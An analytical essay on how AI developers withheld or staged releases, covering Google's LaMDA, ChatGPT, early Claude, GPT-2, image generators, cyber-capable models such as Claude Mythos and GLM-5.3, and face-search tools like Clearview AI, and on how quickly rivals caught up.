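About a week after ChatGPT's release, Google's staff asked their leaders at a meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. Newsio (2022), which carried CNBC's report of the meeting, quotes Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, as saying that the company faced much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was moving more conservatively. Pichai and Dean said that Google had similar capabilities, but that errors would harm it more because people need to trust its answers.

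Google had recent reasons to worry about its reputation. In 2016 Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay after users goaded it into posting support for Hitler. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a Google researcher, said the company had fired her over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google denied this. Lemoine's claims brought more bad publicity. The worry proved reasonable when Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations with its new Bing chatbot in February 2023 after users reported disturbing replies.

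Google gave its safety standards as the reason for refusing to release Meena. It had published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military drone project. The principles required systems to be "built and tested for safety". The refusal counts as reluctance, even if the standard was sensible, because the system worked and Google could have released it.

Protecting search advertising is the motive with the weakest direct evidence. The Journal's sources for it were current and former employees and other people familiar with the company, and no executive has confirmed it. But Google earned about $120 billion from search in the first nine months of 2022, roughly 60% of its revenue, according to Fortune China (2023). It held more than 90% of the search market and Microsoft's Bing about 3%, so a chatbot that disrupted search threatened Google far more than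 Microsoft. Google executives also worried about angering website owners, who would lose visitors if a chatbot summarised their pages.

The remaining motive for holding back was product quality. At the December meeting, Dean said the technology was not yet ready for a broad release, and joked that such a model might tell you elephants lay the largest eggs. A Google spokesman told the Journal there was a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product.

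In April 2026, Pichai said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that LaMDA was an early version of ChatGPT and that Google had conceived the same product. But he said Google had no version that had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback end to end, and the version he saw was "a lot more toxic". He said Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time", and that years of measuring search quality had perhaps given it higher standards than other companies.

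Pichai has an interest in this explanation, since it makes Google look careful rather than slow, but the LaMDA paper supports part of it. The paper describes no reinforcement learning and reports that LaMDA's safety fell well short of the human level. The explanation is also compatible with his claim in December 2022 that Google had similar capabilities, because a model can be as knowledgeable as a rival's and still give much ruder answers.

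Quality cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Google soon relaxed its standard. It announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Google told the Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that because of the excitement at the time it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Bard was probably better than the LaMDA of 2021, but by Google's own account, it was also more willing to release an imperfect chatbot because of the excitement.

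### How OpenAI came to release ChatGPT

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said that OpenAI had considered building a chatbot before it opened its API in 2020, but thought the model was not good enough. He said the only substantial business that customers built on GPT-3, the model in that first API, was writing advertising copy. OpenAI later noticed developers chatting with its models in the Playground, a web page for testing them, and he described this as the main sign that people might want a chatbot.

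Critics answer Altman's complaint about developers by pointing to OpenAI's own rules against open-ended chatbots. Both sides may be right, but about different periods. The rules and the order to Jason Rohrer concerned GPT-3, while the roughly ten months Altman describes were mostly in 2022, when OpenAI had a better model. But a developer who remembered the rules had a good reason not to invest in a product that OpenAI might shut down. If the rules still deterred developers in 2022, OpenAI's reluctance caused some of the delay that Altman blamed on its customers.

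OpenAI's view of the risk had changed by the end of 2022. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that the team did not regard ChatGPT as a completely new risk, because its underlying model, GPT-3.5, was already in use and seemed safe enough. The team invited people inside and outside OpenAI to try to break the chatbot, and tested early versions with a trusted group for a few months. John Schulman said the team's biggest concern was made-up facts. In what he called limited evaluations, ChatGPT was somewhat more factual and safe than models already available, and the team decided that this was enough to release it.

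OpenAI was therefore comparing its chatbot with other language models, while Google was comparing its own with a search engine. Agarwal said that the behaviour people require of a search product is very different from what they expect of a playful chatbot. Because they used different comparisons, the two companies could have found the same faults in the same system and reached opposite decisions about whether to release it.

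OpenAI nearly waited too, because it originally planned to launch a chatbot with its next model, GPT-4, which it had finished training in about August 2022. Staff who had grown used to GPT-4 no longer thought much of GPT-3.5, and many expected a chatbot built on it to flop. Altman preferred to release the chat interface first, partly because he thought introducing it together with GPT-4 would be too great a shock. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that he wanted to test the company's servers before GPT-4 arrived. OpenAI had to pay the early chatbot's testers, who numbered about 200, to use it.

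These accounts suggest that some of the delay came from not knowing how much customers would want a chatbot, and not only from reluctance to release one. OpenAI expected GPT-4 to be important but badly underestimated demand for a chatbot based on the older model. Pichai likewise says that the demand was not fully obvious beforehand. He suspects that OpenAI had a clue Google lacked, because progress between models was easier to see in programming and OpenAI could observe it through its work with GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code.

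### What the conversational training added

A language model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer it, or it may add more questions, as in an exam paper. Early users of GPT-3 got around this by putting several worked examples before their request. InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in January 2022, removed much of the need for these examples.

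ChatGPT's extra training on dialogue made it easier for users to correct a bad first answer. A user could ask for a letter, then ask the chatbot to shorten it and make it friendlier, without repeating the request. Jan Leike told Heaven that the human trainers also rewarded the model for asking a follow-up question when a request was unclear, for admitting it was an AI and for refusing tasks it was not supposed to do. Schulman said it could more easily infer what people wanted.

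As the makers told Heaven, none of this substantially raised the scores on standard tests. Those tests mostly use questions with fixed answers and score one reply to each, so they don't measure how well a model revises its work. The training could therefore make the model far more useful without raising its scores much.

OpenAI also made access easier at the same time. The API required a developer account and some knowledge of prompting, while ChatGPT was a free web page with a text box. Nobody ran an experiment to separate the effects of the two changes, such as putting plain InstructGPT on a free web page. Leike admitted that OpenAI did not understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast, and Altman said much the same in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023).

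### Was LaMDA an equivalent product?

LaMDA was probably as good at conversation as anything OpenAI had in 2021. Its replies made sense 92.3% of the time in Google's tests, and Dean said that employees had engaging lunchtime conversations with the company's internal chatbots during the pandemic. Character Technologies is further evidence that the method was ready. Two of LaMDA's creators founded the company, started again without Google's code or computers, and released a chatbot to the public by the end of 2022.

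However, much of what people asked ChatGPT to do was practical, such as drafting, explaining, summarising and writing programs. Google trained LaMDA to be sensible, specific, interesting, safe and factual, and none of those goals rewards a model for fixing a broken program. Schulman drew the same distinction in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describing Meena and LaMDA as chatbots with personas that people used for fun. Schulman worked for a competitor, but Google's tests support his description, since they measured helpfulness only when LaMDA was playing the role of a mountain or recommending music.

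The training methods also differed. LaMDA relied heavily on generating several replies and discarding the bad ones, although Google also trained it further on 800,000 conversational turns that had passed its own classifiers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the model so that it is less likely to write a bad reply. Pichai says Google had not completed this step.

This was not a difficult step for Google. OpenAI had described the method publicly by early 2022, and Google had a large model, plenty of chips and an established system for collecting human labels. A determined team could probably have built a comparable assistant by the middle or second half of 2022. Bard opened to the public, with a waiting list, on 21 March 2023. By that estimate, Google's holding time for a ChatGPT-like assistant was about four to nine months. For a chatbot that was only good at casual conversation,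 it was 22 months from the first demonstration of LaMDA and more than three years from Meena.

### Anthropic's unreleased Claude

Anthropic, a start-up that former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, also had an unreleased chatbot. It finished training an early version of the chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that the staff of about fifty were in awe of Claude, and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, knew that releasing it could bring the company fame and fortune but worried about the consequences.

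Amodei gave his reasons again on a podcast in February 2026. NDTV quotes him as saying that Anthropic feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He called the decision not to release Claude earlier "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had already started the race.

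The public evidence for this motive comes mainly from Amodei, whose company benefits from a reputation for restraint. There is less doubt that the system existed, since Anthropic had a competitive chatbot ready within months of ChatGPT's launch. Claude meets the four tests for a withheld system more clearly than LaMDA does, because Anthropic had trained it as a general assistant and Amodei says the company waited because it feared the consequences of a release. OpenAI may also have heard about Claude and released ChatGPT sooner as a result, though this is a guess. If so, Anthropic's restraint would have gained little time.

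### What jumped in the winter of 2022–23

ChatGPT reached a million users in early December, within days of its launch, and tens of millions by the time Heaven's article appeared the following March. About six months after the launch, the introduction to an episode of the podcast Honestly gave a figure of more than 100 million users a day, which is probably too high for that date. By 2026 Brockman was talking about a billion users. OpenAI was so unprepared that even its login system became a bottleneck.

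In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, which put the company on track for a valuation of $29 billion (Fortune, 2023). ChatGPT's success may not fully explain the investment, because Pichai recalls that OpenAI had made its deal with Microsoft a couple of months before the launch. Microsoft had also seen OpenAI's unreleased work, and it used GPT-4 in the new version of Bing that it presented on 7 February.

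Rivals became less cautious just as quickly. In January 2023 Google told employees to speed up work on a ChatGPT competitor and intensively test a chatbot called "Apprentice Bard", according to EncycloReader. In February it announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event, and its previews of the chatbot contained factual errors. Mollman (2023) describes a staff meeting in early March at which employees pressed Pichai about the company's plans after a "demoralizing" demonstration of Bard in February. Google still opened Bard to the public later that month. A forecast that the largest companies would stay cautious for years would have been wrong within four months of ChatGPT's launch.

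| System | When a working version existed | When the public could use it | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, later the basis of Bard | May 2021 (first public demonstration) | March 2023, apart from a constrained app in 2022 | 22 months |
| The models behind ChatGPT | early 2022, on sale to developers | November 2022 | 10 months |
| Claude | summer 2022 | March 2023 | 7 to 9 months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | February 2023 in Bing, March under its own name | 6 to 7 months |

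ChatGPT scored only slightly better than earlier models on standard tests, so forecasters who tracked test scores had little to correct in November 2022, while those who tracked users, investment or the number of chatbots on the market would have been badly wrong. GPT-4 was much more capable, and OpenAI held it back for half a year before releasing it in March 2023. People who saw the two releases four months apart might have inferred that AI had made all that progress in between, but OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT.

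Google's experience also suggests how much an organisation can lose by not running a product. Once it stopped holding back, it released a chatbot in less than four months, but it took much longer to make one that people considered as good as OpenAI's. Pichai acknowledges that Google was behind on the most advanced language models, although it had the researchers, chips and data centres to catch up. He thinks outsiders first recognised that Google had caught up when it released Gemini 2.5 in 2025, about two years after Bard.

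## Staged releases from GPT-2 to the restricted models of 2026

Google and Anthropic kept their early chatbots almost entirely to themselves. In 2019, OpenAI had instead released the language model GPT-2 in four stages over nearly nine months. Developers have since staged the release of image generators and, in 2026, of models that are good at breaking into computers. Outsiders usually produced something comparable within about six months, and sometimes much sooner.

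### What the waiting is for

A staged release makes a system available in steps, with time between them to watch for harm. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey, says OpenAI hoped that staging GPT-2's release would give time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. How much time that takes is unsettled, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that serious research on social effects takes several weeks to several years.

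Developers can stage a release by size, starting with a small version of the model. The small version will probably show many of the larger one's behaviors in a weaker form, so researchers can study them at lower risk. This matters most when the developer publishes the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them.

The other common way to stage a release is by user. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers and admits a few people at a time, so it can watch what they do and cut them off. OpenAI switched to this approach with GPT-3 in 2020. One weakness is that the company picks its own examiners, who may fear losing access if they publish something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access.

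### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from eight million web pages. Its best-known sample was a fluent news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which the researchers had picked from ten attempts. OpenAI published a paper on the method but released only the smallest model, because it feared that people would use the largest to write fake news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and phishing messages.

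The other sizes followed in May, August and November. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the last release to 5 November. Between releases, OpenAI shared the larger models with four research institutions. One of them, Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of 10.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
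| February | 124 million | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last doubling in size added only 0.19 points, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing the full model. An earlier Cornell study found that 72% of one group thought GPT-2's news articles were credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen some of the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would, so the 72% figure does not describe the model's average output.

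Detection was harder than OpenAI had hoped. In August OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, but its final detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, 10,000 of them machine-written, and its detector misclassifies 5% of both human-written and machine-written posts. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human-written ones. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

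Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the released models, only some online discussion of spam and phishing. But misuse could still have gone unnoticed, because convincing text that detectors often miss would leave little evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Its summary of the staged release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), still recommends combining staging with research partnerships.

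### The copies that appeared first

OpenAI's critics argued from the start that the delay would mostly hurt honest researchers. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing the checks that science depends on. In the online magazine *The Gradient*, Hugh Zhang compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which people learned to guard against because everyone knew what it could do. Others thought the model was an ordinary advance that had received an unusual amount of publicity.

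The method was public, so anyone with enough computing power could repeat it. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. Several groups also copied OpenAI's caution. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of their text generator, Grover. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June that he had reproduced the full GPT-2. He planned to publish it but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI, partly because he thought the habit of caution was worth protecting.

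On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released a model of the same size as the full GPT-2. They estimated that training it would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, and argued that a model so easy to copy should be available to people working on defences. Their decision alone gave the public a 1.5-billion-parameter model about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. OpenAI released its own after nearly nine months.

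Although larger models were freely available by November, OpenAI completed its schedule to give other developers a test case of a full staged release. GPT-2 meets all four tests for a known method held back by choice. But the delay barely affected the state of the art, because Nvidia had far surpassed GPT-2 before OpenAI finished releasing it.

### DALL·E 2, Imagen and Parti

In 2022 image generators went through the same cycle faster. On 6 April OpenAI presented DALL·E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions. It first admitted a few hundred people, mostly staff, researchers and acquaintances, and put everyone else on a waiting list. OpenAI had removed much of the violent and sexual material from the training pictures. Its rules banned users from making such images or political ones, and for the first months users could not upload photographs of real faces. In July OpenAI began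 inviting a million people from the list.

Google described two comparable systems, Imagen on 23 May and Parti on 22 June, and said each time that it would not release the model to the public for the time being. Its researchers cited possible misuse and the pornography, slurs and social stereotypes in the training data, which they had gathered from the web. Poor image quality does not explain the delay, because Imagen scored 7.3 and DALL·E 2 scored 10.4 on the standard automatic measure, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs and on which lower is better.

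Stable Diffusion became available to everyone on 22 August 2022, with no wait for access. Researchers in Munich and at the start-up Runway had developed it, and the company Stability AI paid for the computing. It is a diffusion model that needs less computation because it works on compressed pictures. A picture 512 pixels square, with three colour values per pixel, contains 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion works on 16,384, or 48 times fewer, so it could run on a good home graphics card. The training run took about 150,000 hours of chip time and cost roughly $600,000, a small sum for OpenAI or Google.

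Stability AI had also planned a staged release. It offered the model on its own servers first, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. The official version came with a filter for sexual images that users could remove by changing a line or two of code.

Stable Diffusion arrived four and a half months after DALL·E 2, three months after Imagen and two months after Parti. OpenAI abolished its waiting list five weeks later, on 28 September. It attributed the decision to better safeguards, but it may also have added computers, since a free image service is expensive to run and limited capacity probably explained some of the queue. OpenAI also had less reason to wait, because Stable Diffusion was out and Midjourney, a small independent laboratory, had let anyone join its image service since July. Google moved more slowly. It put a heavily restricted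 Imagen demonstration in its AI Test Kitchen app that November, and only began testing Imagen in its search engine, with users who opted in, in October 2023.

These substitutes were imperfect. Stable Diffusion was worse than Imagen at following complicated descriptions and spelling words, so users who needed those abilities waited longer than three months.

The open release also produced improvements that a closed one would not have. In late August 2022 Google researchers published DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image model to draw a particular dog or person from a few photographs. They had built it on Imagen and did not release the code. Within weeks outsiders had it working on Stable Diffusion, where thousands of people could refine it.

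### Claude Mythos

Anthropic brought staging by user back to prominence on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to put it on general sale because it considered the model too good at attacking software. Anthropic published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published one for a model it was not selling.

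The first users belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic named Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and seven other outside partners, and also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. Anthropic added about 150 organisations that day (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

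Sceptics suspected that the restriction was partly publicity. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examines this by distinguishing between finding a vulnerability, or weakness, in a program and developing an exploit, which turns a known weakness into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index and fitted a line to earlier models. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about three months ahead.

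The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is much more ambiguous. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, so people were searching far harder than before. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

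Some of the spring's discoveries may therefore have come from an ability that older models already had but nobody had paid to use at that scale. Those discoveries would then reflect a closing adoption gap, which a forecaster could easily mistake for a jump in what AI can do. Mythos did reduce human work, though, by raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws were serious.

Mythos 5 followed in June, again for vetted partners only. American export controls then made it unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved. In November Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5.2 is the public version, with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas, while Mythos 5.2 is for vetted security teams and life scientists. On a test of scientific computing work, the two scored 74.6% and 75.3%,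 according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. For most purposes, ordinary customers got the model at the same time as vetted users, but they still can't use it to build exploits.

### When others caught up with Mythos

Rivals with their own large models caught up with Anthropic's Mythos models in about three months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of even Mythos 5, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's own cheaper models were catching up too. Without its safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a test of complete attacks, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1.

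Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision, took longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The leading open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released in November and February, before Mythos. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model on cyber tasks and well behind the best American models. AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jump as quickly.

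Z.ai then staged the release of GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August but delayed the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tested the model during the delay, and Z.ai then released it to everyone, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, still require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work.

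In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months before its August release. That put it in early 2026, short of Mythos Preview but still dangerous. Fixes for flaws in the Firefox browser appear in its public source code before users receive the update. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study these fixes to identify the flaws, and it produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. A head start for defenders is less useful if attackers can use each fix to find the flaw.

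### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google's restriction of Gemini 4 Carbon was much shorter. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, announced the model on 28 October as Google's strongest, and at first only selected security teams could use it. Google planned to widen access through its Fairwind Program, which has more than 650 partners. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, applicants are governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms, and they must undergo a background check. Only their internal security staff may use the model, and their activity is logged.

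Gemini 4 Carbon led the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, while almost nobody could use it. It scored 59, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57 (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, had gone on sale two weeks earlier and scored 50, according to Google DeepMind. The best model available to customers was therefore nine points behind Carbon if they used only Google's models, but one point behind if they were willing to switch companies.

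Google made Carbon available to developers, companies and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Thirteen days is enough time for security teams to scan some important software, but too little to learn much about misuse. OpenAI's partners had months to study GPT-2, a far weaker model.

Each wait in the table below starts on the date the developer first showed the system. The system must have worked somewhat earlier, so the figures are minimums.

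| System | First shown | Who could use it at first | Comparable system open to anyone | Holding time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | February 2019 | research partners | August 2019, the Brown graduates' copy | 6 months to the copy, nearly 9 to the original |
| DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | a few hundred people, then a waiting list | August 2022, Stable Diffusion | 4½ months to the rival, nearly 6 to open sign-up |
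| Imagen | May 2022 | Google staff | August 2022, Stable Diffusion | 3 months to the rival, about 17 to wider testing in search |
| Parti | June 2022 | Google staff | August 2022, Stable Diffusion | 2 months to the rival |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 50 organisations, about 200 from June | no open-weight equal by mid-October 2026 | over 6 months for open weights |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | vetted security partners | late August 2026, its own weights | 2 weeks |
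| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | selected security teams | November 2026, its own general release | 13 days |

### A jump outside, a slope inside

A staged release, like a withheld system, delays when the public sees a capability, but not when the laboratory develops it. Suppose a laboratory's best internal model gains two points a month on some test, and the laboratory releases its best model in January and again in July, with nothing in between. Customers see no progress for six months and then a jump of 12 points. The staff see steady gains throughout, and the July model falls exactly on the old trend.

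Mythos Preview is one of the few models for which outsiders have test results from two stages of development. Some early tests used an internal checkpoint, a copy saved partway through development. Epoch AI found this version very close to GPT-5.5 in attacking software, which put it perhaps three months ahead of the trend. The version that partners received in April was about seven months ahead. Outsiders who looked only at the announcement saw one big step, while people at Anthropic saw at least two smaller ones. After the later version did better on its tests, AISI concluded that large gains can arrive without a new release. But two versions are too few to show that progress was smooth, and outsiders can't tell how fast the model improved between them because Anthropic has not published the date of the early checkpoint.

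Secrecy also cannot explain why Mythos was ahead of the trend. Epoch AI based its trend line on models' release dates, so a model held for longer than usual falls below the line. A model lands above the line because the laboratory made unusually fast progress or released the model unusually early. Restricted access makes early release easier, since the company can give a model to 50 partners before it has built safeguards for millions of users. If companies normally wait d months and this one waited only e months, steady internal progress would make its model look d − e months ahead.

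Showing Mythos early could explain all seven months of its lead only if labs normally waited at least that long between training a model and releasing it. OpenAI held GPT-4 for six to seven months, but that seems to have been unusual. In January 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, which implies a wait of roughly two to five months before its release in June 2024. Early showing could therefore explain a few months of Mythos's lead. The rest was probably a real acceleration that Anthropic's staff also noticed.

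There is little direct evidence about today's internal models. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that companies increasingly keep systems well ahead of their public ones. Its main example is an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, when the company said it would not release anything at that level for months. That model was experimental, and a research system that excels at one kind of problem may be far from a product. Carbon's 13 days of restricted access suggest a smaller gap between internal and public systems, but they don't show how long Google had been using it before the announcement.

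The gap in ability can change even if the delay before release stays the same. A four-month delay leaves eight points of progress unreleased if models gain two points a month, and 16 if they gain four. The delay may also be getting longer at Anthropic, which paused general releases of new frontier models in November 2026. Epoch AI found that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap equal to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It could only compare open models with closed ones that outsiders had been able to test, so open models were probably further behind the models that laboratories were running internally.

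## Face search, voice cloning and personal agents: products large firms declined to ship

In a staged release, the developer plans to give everyone access eventually. Several large firms made no such promise for face search, voice cloning and personal agents, and much smaller outsiders reached the public first. The large firms really were cautious in all three cases, but their caution delayed public access by less than the best-known accounts imply, because the methods became good enough later than people remember.

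### How face search works

A face-search program turns a photograph into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists in a database. Software finds the face and crops it, and a neural network converts the crop into a code. Google's FaceNet, which its researchers published in 2015, used 128 numbers per face. The training examples came in threes: two photographs of the same person, A and P, and one of somebody else, N. If f(x) is the code for photograph x, training pushed the network towards

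‖f(A) − f(P)‖² + m < ‖f(A) − f(N)‖²,

where the double bars measure the distance between two codes and m is a safety margin. The trained network can also produce codes for people it has never seen, so adding someone to the database takes one photograph and no further training.

Searching a large database is much harder than checking whether two photographs match. Suppose a program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in ten million. A search for one face among 3 billion photographs would then return about 300 false matches. The program can rank the closest matches first, but a person still has to judge them.

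### The tools that Google and Facebook shelved

In 2011 Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said face search was the one technology Google had developed and decided to hold back, according to the *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill (Michigan Public, 2023). OpEdNews reports that he worried people could use it "in a very bad way." Google had bought a specialist company, Pittsburgh Pattern Recognition, and Apple had bought another, Polar Rose. A SiliconANGLE review (2023) of Hill's book *Your Face Belongs to Us* reports that Google, Apple and several other large firms stopped their projects because they were afraid to deploy them.

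Facebook had a working prototype that recognized faces by early 2017. Hill reported that an engineer wore a cap with a smartphone strapped to the brim, and the phone spoke the names of colleagues he looked at. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the company's Andrew Bosworth told staff in 2021 that using face recognition to name people at a dinner party was "hugely controversial" and needed a public debate. Hill told the Harvard Gazette (2023) that technology companies had all agreed nobody should build an app that identifies strangers from a photograph. This was probably a shared taboo rather than a formal pact.

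The firms also had legal reasons for caution. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue companies that collect their face data without consent, and EFF, an American digital rights group, credits it with effectively curbing face recognition in the state. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case, over software that suggested names for people in users' photographs. It shut that system down in 2021 and deleted more than a billion stored face codes, according to Digital Trends.

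### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York start-up, invented very little. Hill reported in January 2020 that its founder, Hoan Ton-That, had hired one engineer to write programs that copied photographs from public websites and another to build a face recogniser from academic papers. Peter Thiel, an early investor, put in $200,000. By the time of Hill's report, the database held more than 3 billion images from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and other sites, and hundreds of police forces had tried it.

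*Clearview AI scraped the internet to build a facial-recognition tool* (Hill, 2021) explains that Clearview kept quiet at first because its founders worried about how people would react. Once the public knew, Facebook, LinkedIn, Venmo and Google sent letters demanding that it stop. Police have used the software to investigate child abuse and to identify people who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. But Randal Quran Reid, a Georgia man who had never been to Louisiana, spent six days in jail in 2022 after Louisiana police relied on a mistaken Clearview match.

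Clearview faced penalties later, but they did not close it. Privacy regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview disputes that European privacy law applies to it. In the United States, a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union barred it from selling its database to most private companies. Another settlement, which a judge approved in 2025, gives people whose faces Clearview collected a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time.

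Clearview sold to the police, but ordinary people could soon search for faces too. PimEyes, which two Polish programmers started in 2017, lets anyone upload a face and see where else it appears online. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reports that it finds people in the background of photographs they didn't know existed. Its owner says it blocks users in 27 countries, including China, Iran and Russia, for fear that governments would use it against protesters.

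### How long face search really waited

The almost nine years between Schmidt's remark and Hill's exposé overstate the delay, because in 2011 nobody had yet applied the deep networks that made face recognition reliable. Facebook's DeepFace came close to human accuracy at comparing pairs of photographs in 2014, and FaceNet surpassed it a year later. Google's 2011 tool may have worked well on clear portraits and a modest database, but it would probably have returned too many false matches to be useful on billions of casual snapshots.

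If face search became feasible in 2015, users in one country waited only about a year for it. In February 2016 a small Russian company, NTechLab, launched FindFace, which matched photographs of strangers to profiles on the social network VKontakte. Clearview got its first police customers between three and four years after FaceNet. Google and Facebook's restraint still mattered, because they had far more labelled photographs than anyone else and could have offered a better product to billions of people.

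### Meta's glasses

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since relaxed that restraint. MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026), following a *New York Times* report, described a feature that would tell wearers who they were looking at. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly wanted it to set the glasses apart from rivals. An internal document proposed introducing it at a conference for blind people. The document also noted that privacy campaigners would be busy with other matters, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses*.

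In June 2026 WIRED found dormant face-recognition code in the phone app for Meta's smart glasses, which had more than 50 million downloads. Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, reports that the main components had been in the app since January and that Meta said it was only exploring the idea. The code compared faces with a database on the wearer's phone, so it was much narrower than a search of the whole web.

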